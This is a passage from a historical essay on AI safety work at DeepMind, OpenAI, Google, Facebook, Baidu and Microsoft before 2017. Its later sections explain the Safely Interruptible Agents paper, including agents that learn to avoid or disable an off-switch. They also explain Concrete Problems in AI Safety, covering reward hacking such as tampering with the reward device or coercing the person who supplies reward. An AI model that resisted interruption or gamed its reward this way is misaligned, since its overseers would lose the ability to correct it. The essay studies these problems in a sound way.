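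This outcome casts doubt on the strongest reading of Hodson's findings, that the 2014 agreement securely placed AGI beyond Google's control. If it had, the founders would have had much less reason to negotiate for a new legal structure. They may also have wanted independence for other reasons, since relations between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, by then Google's chief executive, were tense around 2017. Still, they evidently did not think the agreement was enough.

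### The first safety staff

While the founders negotiated over control of AGI, hardly anyone at DeepMind was working on making it safe. The best-documented safety researcher there before late 2016 was Orseau, who co-wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* and studied ideal agents of the kind Legg and Hutter had described.

At the end of 2016 the team hired more researchers, including Krakovna of FLI, who had just finished a doctorate in statistics, and Jan Leike, who came from FHI and, like Legg, had been Hutter's doctoral student. DeepMind had recruited its safety team largely from agent theory and the few non-profits where people were already discussing the long-term risk, rather than from the groups that trained networks to play games.

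The main people working on safety at Google Brain were Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané, who all helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei, a physicist by training, had worked on speech recognition at Baidu before Google, and he left for OpenAI later in 2016. Olah also worked on visualising neural networks, and Mané was a software engineer. Safety cannot have been a full-time job for all of them, because Farquhar's spending figure covered only the equivalent of half a full-time employee at Google Brain.

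Google Brain existed to serve Google's products, so it is not surprising that it had few safety researchers. The terms of the DeepMind sale also seem not to have covered Google Brain's work. Even if the ethics board had functioned well, it would have overseen only one of Google's two AI laboratories, and the other was developing many of the same techniques.

### Why DeepMind waited six years

DeepMind's delay in forming a safety team is much harder to explain. Legg had given human-level AI a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2018. At the end of 2011 he also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind went six years without a safety team and assembled its first one about three years before the end of that eight-year period.

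DeepMind's leaders tended to say that it was too early. In 2016 Hassabis said the company's engineers did not yet need ethics advice when planning new experiments, because they were "nowhere near" anything worrying. Legg had made a similar argument in 2011 with his chicken-and-egg problem. DeepMind's results gave this view some support. Legg had said that human-level AI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games and transfer its understanding from one to another, but DQN had to start from scratch on each Atari game.

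But researchers could do some alignment work without an AGI to study. *Corrigibility* had required no trained network, and Orseau's research on interruption used the kind of theory that Legg knew from his doctorate. Legg had said that some theoretical issues were worth considering, and few people were better qualified to consider them. The founders also demanded an ethics board in 2014, even though there was nothing yet for it to oversee. That year 9to5Google quoted an MIT Technology Review profile whose writer saw the board as a strong sign that Hassabis expected rapid progress. Bostrom compared putting off safety questions to leaving all preparation for an exam until the night before.

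Safety research also competed with other priorities for money and people, which was a serious constraint before the sale. Thiel's first investment, about $2.25 million, would have paid for one safety researcher for seven and a half years at Farquhar's rate of $300,000 a year, with nothing left to build AI. Any deep-learning researcher whom DeepMind assigned to safety would have been unavailable for Atari or AlphaGo. Mallaby depicts Hassabis as seeing himself first as a scientist and valuing knowledge for its own sake, an outlook that would also have favoured research on intelligence over research on its dangers.

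A shortage of money is a poor explanation for the slow hiring after January 2014. At the same rate, a safety researcher would have cost Google less than a two-thousandth of DeepMind's purchase price each year, yet the team did not grow for almost three more years. Candidates were few, but DeepMind eventually recruited from the same small pool of non-profits and agent theorists, and could presumably have hired one or two people earlier if its leaders had considered it urgent.

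The founders' faith in governance fits the dates better. They relied first on independence, then on the conditions of sale, and Hassabis hoped that a single careful team would handle the final stages of development. Someone with that plan might reasonably postpone technical safety research, because the best scientists would do it later, when they knew what kind of system they had. Faith in governance and the belief that it was too early for safety research therefore supported each other. The plan began to stop working in the second half of 2015, when the oversight board failed and OpenAI was founded. DeepMind expanded its safety staff about a year later.

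The timing does not prove that the board's failure led DeepMind to hire safety researchers, and no DeepMind founder is on record as saying it did. Any of three other developments could have prompted the hiring. AlphaGo had made AI's progress look faster, OpenAI was competing for the few people who worked on safety, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had given machine-learning researchers a list of problems to work on.

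Legg's fear of an arms race suggests that the founders also had a reason to keep quiet about AGI. Hassabis had told Musk about the danger in 2012, and three years later Musk was funding a competitor. Soon after the sale to Google, the person who had interviewed Legg in 2011 asked him for a follow-up on whether his opinion of the risks had changed and what he could say about the ethics board. Legg replied that DeepMind was not doing any media. By 2016 Hassabis was noting with satisfaction that the physicist Stephen Hawking had stopped warning about human extinction since they met.

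DeepMind was mostly silent, but at the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, the Future of Life Institute listed Legg on a panel with Yudkowsky about the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. Musk was a speaker in the same session.

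## OpenAI, Facebook, Baidu and Microsoft

By the end of 2016, OpenAI had one or two people working on alignment. There is no evidence that Facebook or Baidu had anyone working on it. Microsoft had researchers on related problems, and one of its senior managers, Eric Horvitz, was personally funding a long-term study of AI.

### How OpenAI's founders made the case to each other

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of non-profit. Hassabis had hoped for much the same arrangement, with DeepMind as the project. Altman and Musk's exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, which collects emails from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI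 and from OpenAI's blog.

A month later Altman proposed a fuller plan to Musk. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. Safety should be "a first-class requirement". The laboratory would start with seven to ten people, and a foundation would own the technology. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the internet entrepreneurs Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was unclear. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

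Musk has since given a different account of OpenAI's origin. At the trial of his lawsuit in April 2026, he repeated that OpenAI would not exist if Page had not called him a speciesist, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). If that quarrel took place at the birthday party of July 2015, it came after Altman had proposed the laboratory and Musk had agreed. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, dates the quarrel to 2013, which would fit Musk's story better.

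In these emails, safety mostly meant control over what the laboratory released. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an October 2015 email in which Altman proposed a Safety Board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he planned a bylaw requiring the directors' consent before anyone released technology that could compromise humanity's safety. The researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule.

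Such rules could keep a dangerous system from the public, but they could not help anyone build a system that did what its makers wanted. A system that could resist its makers might also do harm during testing, before anyone asked the board about releasing it. In the published emails of 2015, Altman and Musk discuss salaries, stock and board seats, but not how many researchers should work on safety or what those researchers would do.

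Musk worried most about one company controlling AI. He suggested the name "Freemind" as the opposite of what he saw as DeepMind's wish to rule everyone, and in February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He told the court that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "There was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Preventing one company from controlling AI is a different problem from alignment. A company could solve alignment and use its obedient AI to dominate everyone else, while having many AI companies would not ensure that any of them could control its AI.

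### The announcement

OpenAI announced its existence on 11 December 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in commitments from its backers. An earlier draft of the announcement gave the figure as $100 million, but Musk thought this would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and he offered to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI (2015) expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years. It raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others as a non-profit, according to an OpenAI blog post that Fortune (2024) covered.

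The announcement contained little about safety. Altman and Musk had each drafted an opening three days earlier, and neither draft mentioned safety. In the final version, OpenAI wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reposted the text for FLI the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later. "Safely" was the announcement's only use of "safe" or any related word, and a later copy on OpenAI's website omits the word. OpenAI did warn that human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", and "built incorrectly" is a fair short description of an alignment failure.

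OpenAI named nine founding researchers and engineers, none of whom was known for alignment research. Two of them, Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, had helped write the paper that introduced adversarial examples.

### Openness as a safety measure

Altman and Musk argued publicly that openness would make AI safer. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. In the same interview, Altman said he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, and that it would be open source and usable by everyone. Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and keep the bad ones in check, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He said that if there were only one AI, a billion times more powerful than anything else, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into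 the wrong hands.

For this to work, the AIs have to be about equally capable, or the strongest can overpower the rest. Having many AIs also gives no protection unless their owners can control them.

In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), posted on his blog Slate Star Codex six days after the launch, Scott Alexander attacked both assumptions. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests is faster. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him enough of a lead to do the testing. But if Dr. Good publishes his designs, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download them and run them at once.

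The danger is greatest in what Alexander called a hard takeoff, where AI goes from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability in, say, a month. There would then be no long period in which many people owned roughly equal AIs, and tests on the cow-level system might reveal little about how its successor would behave. He accepted that openness made sense if progress was slow and control was easy, but thought it would then prevent only fairly modest harm, because governments could restrain a company that monopolised AI. If an AI could defeat a government before the government could react, that would be a hard takeoff, and openness would no longer help.

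Hibbard responded in March 2016, in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, that the first human-level AI would require computing on a large scale. If only a few large organisations could afford it, a published design would be of little use to a careless individual, though it would still help a careless company. People who worked on AI safety were divided. Krakovna (2016) observed in *Clopen AI* that many of them were afraid of letting a small group build AGI and choose its values. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) takes a middle position, that openness would probably do mostly good in the short term but its later effects were complex.

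OpenAI's leaders privately conceded much of Alexander's point. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is blacked out in the published emails sent Musk the article and asked for his counter-arguments. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", but did not argue that it made anyone safer. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

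This position was not entirely secret. In December 2015 an OpenAI researcher told an interviewer that the organisation was not obliged to share everything, so its name was a misnomer (Krakovna, 2015, *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*). In March 2016 Brockman drafted a similar answer for *Wired*. But Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei called it an early misconception that OpenAI would build AGI without precautions and hand out copies, though the part about copies was close to what Altman had said.

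### Safety research at OpenAI in 2016

OpenAI spent much of its first year competing for researchers. The day after the launch, it raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000, and by February 2016 it was offering new researchers $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000. That pay alone came to about $300,000, which Farquhar assumed was the full cost of a safety researcher, including overheads and computing. His spending figure for OpenAI is therefore probably too low for the number of people he counted. OpenAI also wanted to hire Ian Goodfellow, who had worked on adversarial examples. Brockman described him to Musk as one of the two best scientists in the field whom OpenAI did not have, but did not mention that work.

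Amodei joined OpenAI around July 2016. He told Wiblin that it had talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside existing AI research. A year later, its safety team was Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with a third person due to join within weeks. The two made up about 3.6% of OpenAI's roughly 55 staff, almost the same share that Glass.ai found across four much larger companies in 2026.

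The effort in 2016 was smaller still. Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, when *Concrete Problems* came out that June, and Amodei could have contributed at most about half a person-year after he arrived. Farquhar's spending figure implies 1.5 person-years, so Amodei's colleagues would have had to contribute another full year of work. That is possible, since John Schulman of OpenAI also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, but the figure looks high.

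Besides its part in that paper, OpenAI produced two pieces of work relevant to safety by the end of the year. One was the boat-race demonstration, in which an agent learned to collect points without finishing the race. The other was Universe, a software platform that let a program play thousands of browser games using the images on the screen. Amodei, who helped with it, saw it as a test bed for safety, where researchers could train an agent on one racing game, move it to another and study how it misbehaved. The platform proved awkward for machine learning because its parts were not synchronized, and by mid-2017 OpenAI was moving to a different design.

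The founders had made safety a first-class requirement, yet their messages from 2016 are mostly about catching up with DeepMind. In February Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months. In December he worried that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up, and that making it a non-profit might have reduced its urgency. Draft terms that Altman sent him in September would have let OpenAI buy $60 million of computing from Microsoft over three years for $10 million. That is $20 million of computing a year, more than twelve times what Farquhar thought all the companies together spent on safety research in 2016.

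In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017), Amodei gave a more general explanation for the shortage. Research on safety and on understanding how networks reach their answers pays off partly now but mostly later, so companies tend to invest too little in it. Machine learning also had more promising directions than researchers, so the researchers' own interests largely determined what got done. By this explanation, a laboratory would get a safety team when someone who wanted to do the work arrived, regardless of what its founders had written to each other.

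The 2026 trial added little about how much safety research the founders had planned. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned lawyers early on to avoid broader concerns about AI, ABC News reported. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that safety had not been a priority for Musk, according to ARY News' *Elon Musk wanted 'keys to kingdom,' OpenAI lawyer says at trial*. The best evidence for this came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, who testified that at a staff meeting in February 2018 he had called Musk's rush towards AGI reckless and Musk had called him a jackass (The American Bazaar, 2026). But the quarrel happened more than a year after the end of 2016, and Achiam still worked for OpenAI, which Musk was suing. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

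### Facebook and Baidu

Mark Zuckerberg thought the danger from AI was far-fetched. In April 2016 a New York Times journalist sent Musk's office some of Zuckerberg's recent remarks and asked for a reaction. Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that disease and violence were much more likely to cause disaster. He said machines would remain subservient unless "we really mess something up", and alignment researchers wanted to study how that might happen.

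The heads of the two companies' laboratories were sceptical as well. At a symposium during NIPS in December 2015, LeCun stressed how many unknown obstacles lay between current systems and general AI, and Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. According to Krakovna, who helped organise the event, Ng also said that research on long-term safety was not his cup of tea but that someone should be working on it.

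LeCun thought the main benefit of interpretability, the study of how a network reaches its answers, was to make systems more robust. He expected progress in transfer learning (applying what a system has learned on one task to another) to achieve this anyway, so he might have seen little reason to hire a separate safety team for his laboratory.

There is no evidence that Facebook or Baidu employed anyone to work on alignment between 2012 and 2016. Farquhar listed no team at either company, and could have missed someone who worked on the subject quietly, but probably not a group that published. Facebook's closest contribution came from Rob Fergus, who co-wrote the first paper on adversarial examples. Amodei worked on speech recognition at Baidu.

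General AI was an acceptable research goal at Facebook, even while the company's chief executive was dismissing fears about it. In 2015 Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni of Facebook's AI laboratory published *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, which proposed machines that would learn new tasks by communicating with people.

### Microsoft and the One Hundred Year Study

Two of Microsoft's best-known figures disagreed about the risk from AI. In January 2015 Horvitz, who ran Microsoft Research's main laboratory, told the BBC that he did not expect people to lose control of AI. Days later Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and then an adviser to the company, wrote in an online question-and-answer session that superintelligence concerned him and that he did not understand why others were not concerned.

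Horvitz nevertheless did more than most company researchers to get the question studied. He had organised a panel on long-term AI for the field's main professional society in 2008 and 2009. In December 2014 Stanford University announced a successor, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz had proposed and which he and his wife, Mary, funded. A standing committee would commission a report on AI and its effects every few years for a century. Horvitz's framing paper for the study lists 18 topics, including privacy, law, war and the economy. Under another, loss of control of AI systems, he asked what research could address the possibility of a dangerous superintelligence.

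The first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016. Its panel, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, examined how AI might affect a typical North American city over the next 15 years, in areas such as transport, health care and policing. The panel found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Because it looked only as far as 2030, it could say little about the loss of control that Horvitz had listed. It was also a Stanford study funded by the Horvitzes, so it does not count as alignment research at Microsoft.

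Microsoft's researchers worked on privacy, fairness and the reliability of current systems. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The hospital records made asthma appear to lower the risk, because doctors gave asthmatic patients more intensive care. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent those patients home. Caruana's group used a type of model that graphs the effect of each factor, so that doctors could find and correct such errors. The program had learned a real pattern in its data that its makers did not want it to use, as Google's program had when it drew dumbbells with muscular arms attached.

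One Microsoft project came closer to alignment. In November 2016 Zachary Lipton, a doctoral student, and four of the company's researchers proposed giving reinforcement-learning agents an "intrinsic fear". They trained a second network to predict how likely the agent was to reach a catastrophe soon, then penalised the agent in proportion to that likelihood. This addressed safe exploration, one of the problems in *Concrete Problems*. But it was a single project, and Farquhar listed no alignment team at Microsoft.

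### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, DeepMind and its parent Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Horvitz and Suleyman were its interim co-chairs, and LeCun represented Facebook. The companies would fund it but promised people from outside the industry an equal share of its board seats. The partnership planned to support research, recommend good practice and inform the public, but not to lobby governments.

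The founders listed the subjects they had in mind: ethics, fairness and inclusivity; transparency, privacy and interoperability; collaboration between people and AI systems; and trustworthiness, reliability and robustness. They also agreed on eight principles. In one, they committed to making AI robust and reliable and keeping it within secure constraints. In another, they committed to making its workings understandable to people. Alignment research could have fitted under either, but none of the eight mentioned human-level AI, superintelligence or loss of control.

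The companies had to agree on a text that both Zuckerberg's and DeepMind's representatives could sign, and fairness and reliability already mattered to every company's products. OpenAI, whose founders had talked about AGI more openly than anyone else in the industry, was not a founding member of the Partnership. In January 2017 the Partnership named Amodei to its board.

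## The first alignment papers from company laboratories

The Partnership on AI's founding principles did not mention loss of control, but researchers at two of its member companies had published on the subject three months earlier. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, June 2016) proved that some learning programs will not learn to resist an off-switch. Later that month, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five ways an AI system could do harm by accident and suggested experiments on each. These are the earliest well-known alignment papers from company laboratories, although several of the people who wrote them worked elsewhere. Armstrong, for example, had a post at FHI and, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), was also a research associate at MIRI.

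### The robot that stayed indoors

Orseau and Armstrong start with a robot at a warehouse. It earns a reward of 0.6 for staying inside to sort boxes and 1 for going outside to carry boxes in, because its owners care more about the boxes outside. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, somebody has to shut it down quickly and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing for that trip.

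If each trip counts as one step, going outside now earns an average reward of 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so a robot that learns from its rewards will stay inside. Its owners only wanted to keep it dry, but they have in effect changed its job. Here the mistake means that some boxes don't get carried in, but a robot with more options might learn to protect its reward by disabling the off-switch.

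Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data would probably introduce another bias. For example, if people tend to interrupt when something is going wrong, the remaining trips will make dangerous behaviour look safer than it is. Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent a compensatory reward to cancel the effect of an interruption, and the *Corrigibility* paper built on that idea. In the new paper, he and Orseau left the rewards unchanged and changed what controls the agent's actions.

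### The interruption scheme

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent has its own policy, π, which it improves as it learns. Three further parts make up the interruption scheme:

- *I*(*h*) is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, given the history *h* of everything the agent has done and observed. It could be 1 when the robot reaches the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a signal by remote control.
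- σ is the interrupting policy, which might make the robot step back from the cliff or stop moving.
- θ is a cap, also between 0 and 1, on the chance that an interruption takes effect.

The probability that the agent takes action *a* is then a mixture of the two policies:

P(*a* | *h*) = θ *I*(*h*) σ(*a* | *h*) + (1 − θ *I*(*h*)) π(*a* | *h*)

Suppose θ is 0.9 and the robot is at the door in the rain, so *I* is 1. Under the interrupting policy the robot always goes indoors, and under its own policy it would go indoors 20% of the time. Its overall probability of going indoors is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

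The mixing takes place inside the agent. Together, θ and *I* give the chance that the agent switches policies once someone has pressed the button, not how often someone presses it. The learning program treats an interruption as if the agent had "decided" to act differently for a while, rather than as a change in the warehouse. This matters because some learning programs can work out the value of good behaviour while behaving differently.

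### What counts as safe

An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions do not stop it from learning the original task. To check this, imagine letting the agent run for a long time with interruptions, then promising never to interrupt it again. From that point, compare the reward it can expect under its own policy with the reward it could expect under the best possible policy for the original task. The agent passes if the gap shrinks to zero as the period of interruptions grows longer:

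V(best policy) − V(agent's own policy) → 0

V is the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent must pass for any *I* and σ the operators choose, with some schedule on which θ rises towards 1, so that the button eventually works nearly every time. Orseau and Armstrong also define a weaker version, which requires only that the average gap shrink towards zero over time.

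One of their proofs uses an example small enough to work by hand. An agent can stay in its starting position, for a reward of 0.9, or move to a second position, for a reward of 1. In the second position it can get a reward of 1 again, but an interruption there forces it to take an action with no reward. Each step of delay halves a reward's value.

With no interruptions, an agent that moves and keeps earning 1 collects 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. An agent that always stays collects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so moving is better. If interruptions take effect at least half the time in the second position, the first reward is still 1, but the next is worth at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. All later rewards together are worth at most 0.5, even if nobody interrupts again. The total is at most 1.75, so staying is now better. An agent that takes the interruptions into account will never visit the second position, so nobody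 will ever interrupt it.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether an agent falls into this trap depends on a detail of how it learns. Two standard reinforcement-learning programs, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimates. The entry Q(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward the program expects after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, the program moves the entry part of the way towards a target, which combines the reward *r* it has just received with the estimated value of what comes next:

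Q-learning's target: *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa's target: *r* + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *s*′ is the new state, and γ is the discount on later rewards, 0.5 in the example. Q-learning looks up the value of the best action available in the new state, while Sarsa looks up the value of the action *a*′ that the agent actually takes there.

Suppose an agent has already learned the right values for the uninterrupted task. Moving is worth 2, and staying for one step before moving is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. In the second position, the action the agent would choose is worth 2, and the one an interruption forces on it is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. An operator then begins to interrupt half the time. Q-learning's target for moving is still 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because it uses the value of the best next action even when an interruption prevents the agent from taking it. Sarsa's target is 2 without an interruption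 and 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 with one, which averages 1.75. Its estimate for moving falls below 1.9, and the agent starts to stay where it is.

Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible without modification, given enough exploration, but Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be fixed with a small change. When an interruption occurs, the modified version draws *a*′ from the agent's own policy and uses it in the target, as if there had been no interruption.

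DeepMind's Atari player, DQN, used a form of Q-learning, so the result concerned a kind of program that the company used. But the proof covers only Q-learning that stores its values in a table, with a separate entry for every state and action, while DQN estimated them with a neural network. The proof also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which is a large assumption for a theory of safety because it means that nothing the agent does is irreversible.

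### Leaving room for exploration

Q-learning's estimates become correct only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If someone stopped the warehouse robot at the door every time, it would never learn the reward for carrying boxes. The cap θ therefore has to stay below 1 as it rises towards 1.

Orseau and Armstrong give a schedule that achieves this. On the *n*th visit to a state, the agent takes a random action with probability *c*/√*n*, and an interruption takes effect with probability at most 1 − *c*′/√*n*, where *c* and *c*′ are constants above 0 and at most 1. The chance that the agent takes a random action without being interrupted on that visit is therefore at least *cc*′/*n*. Since 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, the agent will try every action infinitely often, even though the probability that an interruption takes effect can approach 1.

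The drawback is that the button sometimes fails to interrupt the agent. With *c*′ set to 1, it works 90% of the time on the hundredth visit to a state and 99% of the time on the ten-thousandth. A smaller *c*′ makes the button more reliable from the start but slows the agent's learning in the states where people interrupt it.

The paper ends with a much more powerful, idealised agent. It can learn any environment that a computer could simulate without randomness, though no real computer could run it. AIXI can fail to learn the best behaviour without extra exploration, so the paper uses a related agent that Hutter had designed with Tor Lattimore. This agent goes through a list of all possible models of the world, acts on the first one that fits its experience, and occasionally explores at random. The paper proves that a slightly modified version is safely interruptible in the weaker sense.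 The button's reliability for this agent is 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1) at step *t*, which rises very slowly. With natural logarithms, it reaches 90% after about 22,000 steps and 99% after about 10⁴³.

### What the interruption result leaves out

Orseau and Armstrong offered the idealised agent as a counter-example to the fear, which they attributed to Bostrom and others, that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. The example refutes the claim that every extremely capable agent must resist, but it does not show that the agents people build will be harmless in this way.

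The guarantee does not cover an agent that plans around its off-switch. Suppose an agent's model of the world includes the operator, and it predicts that going out in the rain will lead to a shutdown. As in the two-position example, it will stay where it is, or it will find some other way to avoid the operator. The researchers proved that an agent which does the best it can given the interruptions is not, in general, safely interruptible. Even their idealised agent is safe only because it plans as though it will choose all its future actions itself. They found learning rules that ignore interruptions, but no way to make an agent disregard an interruption it already expects.

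An indifferent agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it, so it has no reason to break the button but also no reason to protect it. If the shortest route to the boxes runs over the receiver, the robot will drive over it. The guarantee also holds only in the long run and assumes that the designers gave the agent the right reward.

Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every learning program could be made safely interruptible so easily, and mentioned programs that search directly for a good policy as a doubtful case. Their scheme was also unsuited to planned interruptions. If a robot is switched off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, its owners would like it to put down whatever it is carrying just beforehand, so it has to expect the interruption.

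In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky treated interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, the design of an advanced agent that allows its makers to correct their mistakes. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016) described the work less carefully, as a kill switch for rogue AI systems. The interruptibility paper was about the harder problem of keeping a learning program from treating the switch as something to avoid.

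### How *Concrete Problems* came to be written

Amodei described the origin of the other paper in a Future of Life Institute podcast with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (Conn, *Transcript*, 2016). His worry began with speech recognition. A program trained on clear recordings of Americans could be almost as accurate as a person but do terribly on foreign accents or background noise. At Google he saw the company's photo software label people of colour as gorillas. Nothing in the program identified this as offensive, and Amodei blamed both the classifier and its training data. He then became interested in reinforcement learning, which Google was starting to use to control the power in its data centres, where a mistake could have physical consequences.

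When he looked for earlier research on such failures, he found a fair amount, but it was scattered across fields that rarely referred to one another, and much of it was older than the recent progress in deep learning. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but for the time being he wanted to keep to the kinds of system that people were building. He saw room between the scattered research and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's writing for a paper that would collect the existing work and set out what to do next.

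Part of the thinking came from outside the companies. The passage on supervising an agent with limited feedback draws heavily on an informal essay on the AI control blog of Christiano, then at Berkeley. An FLI grant supported his work on the paper, so a little of Musk's donation went into it. Jacob Steinhardt, another co-author, was at Stanford. But Amodei and colleagues also thank Legg, Orseau, Sutskever, Norvig and Corrado for detailed feedback, so senior people at DeepMind, Google and OpenAI had engaged with the paper before it came out.

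### Accidents and the cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues called their subject "accidents", meaning cases where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. This excludes deliberate misuse of AI, privacy, fairness and the effect on jobs, all of which they considered important but separate.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by the source of the mistake. The designer may give the system the wrong objective, which can lead to side effects and reward hacking. The objective may be right but take too much time or money to check often, a problem called scalable oversight. Or the system may have the right objective but go wrong because it has not learned enough, either while it is exploring or after it moves to a new setting. The paper illustrates all five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

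If the robot earns its reward only for moving a box across the room, it will knock over a vase in its path whenever that is quicker. Its designers could penalise breaking the vase, but an office contains too many things to list. They could instead penalise any change, for example by measuring how far the room has moved from its original state, but the robot would then try to prevent all change, including whatever the people in the office were doing. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define for a robot holding a heavy box, because if it goes limp, it drops the box. The penalty also depends on how the designers describe the room, since a spinning fan could count as staying the same or as changing constantly.

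Reward hacking means collecting the reward without doing the job. A robot that earns reward when it sees no mess can close its eyes, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. If designers reward a robot for using bleach, because clean offices use a lot of it, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Reward hacking had already occurred in real systems. Amodei and colleagues cite an evolutionary program that was supposed to produce a circuit for keeping time but instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing.

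Amodei and colleagues thought that these cases had common causes and were not just individual designers' mistakes. An agent rarely observes everything its reward is supposed to measure, and a more complicated system has more bugs for it to find. If a neural network calculates the reward, it may have blind spots like those that adversarial examples exploit. Some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with it. If a person provides the reward instead, the agent has a reason to coerce that person. Once an agent has found an easy source of reward, it also has no reason to stop using it.

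One of their proposed defences is to make the reward function an agent too, which would search for situations that the robot rates highly but a person would rate low. But the checking agent has to be more powerful, in some sense, than the agent it checks, and its designers then have to trust it. A simpler defence is to cap the reward, which removes the incentive to seek enormous payoffs. But a cap wouldn't stop a cleaning robot from shutting its eyes to avoid seeing a mess, because that earns only the ordinary reward for a clean office.

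Oversight is the problem of judging the robot's work when judging it well takes a lot of time. Its designers might want a user to be happy with the office after inspecting it for several hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but if it asks about every object, it saves its owner little work. In the podcast, Amodei added the example of a concert ticket, which becomes rubbish only after the concert.

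To address this, the paper proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward only occasionally and learns to predict it from signs that are easier to check. The cleaning robot might find that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a thorough inspection quite well, and later that the amount of visible dirt predicts the answer. But visible dirt becomes misleading if the robot sweeps dirt under a rug, so the occasional inspections have to be careful enough to include looking there.

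Exploration is dangerous because a learning agent has to try actions whose results it does not know. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers often handle this by writing fixed rules for known dangers. For example, a rule can make a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when designers can foresee what might go wrong, which is much harder for an agent that runs a power grid. The agent could ask a person before doing anything risky, but it may need to act too often or too fast for that. It would also have to recognise which actions are risky, which is difficult because it is exploring to find out what they do.

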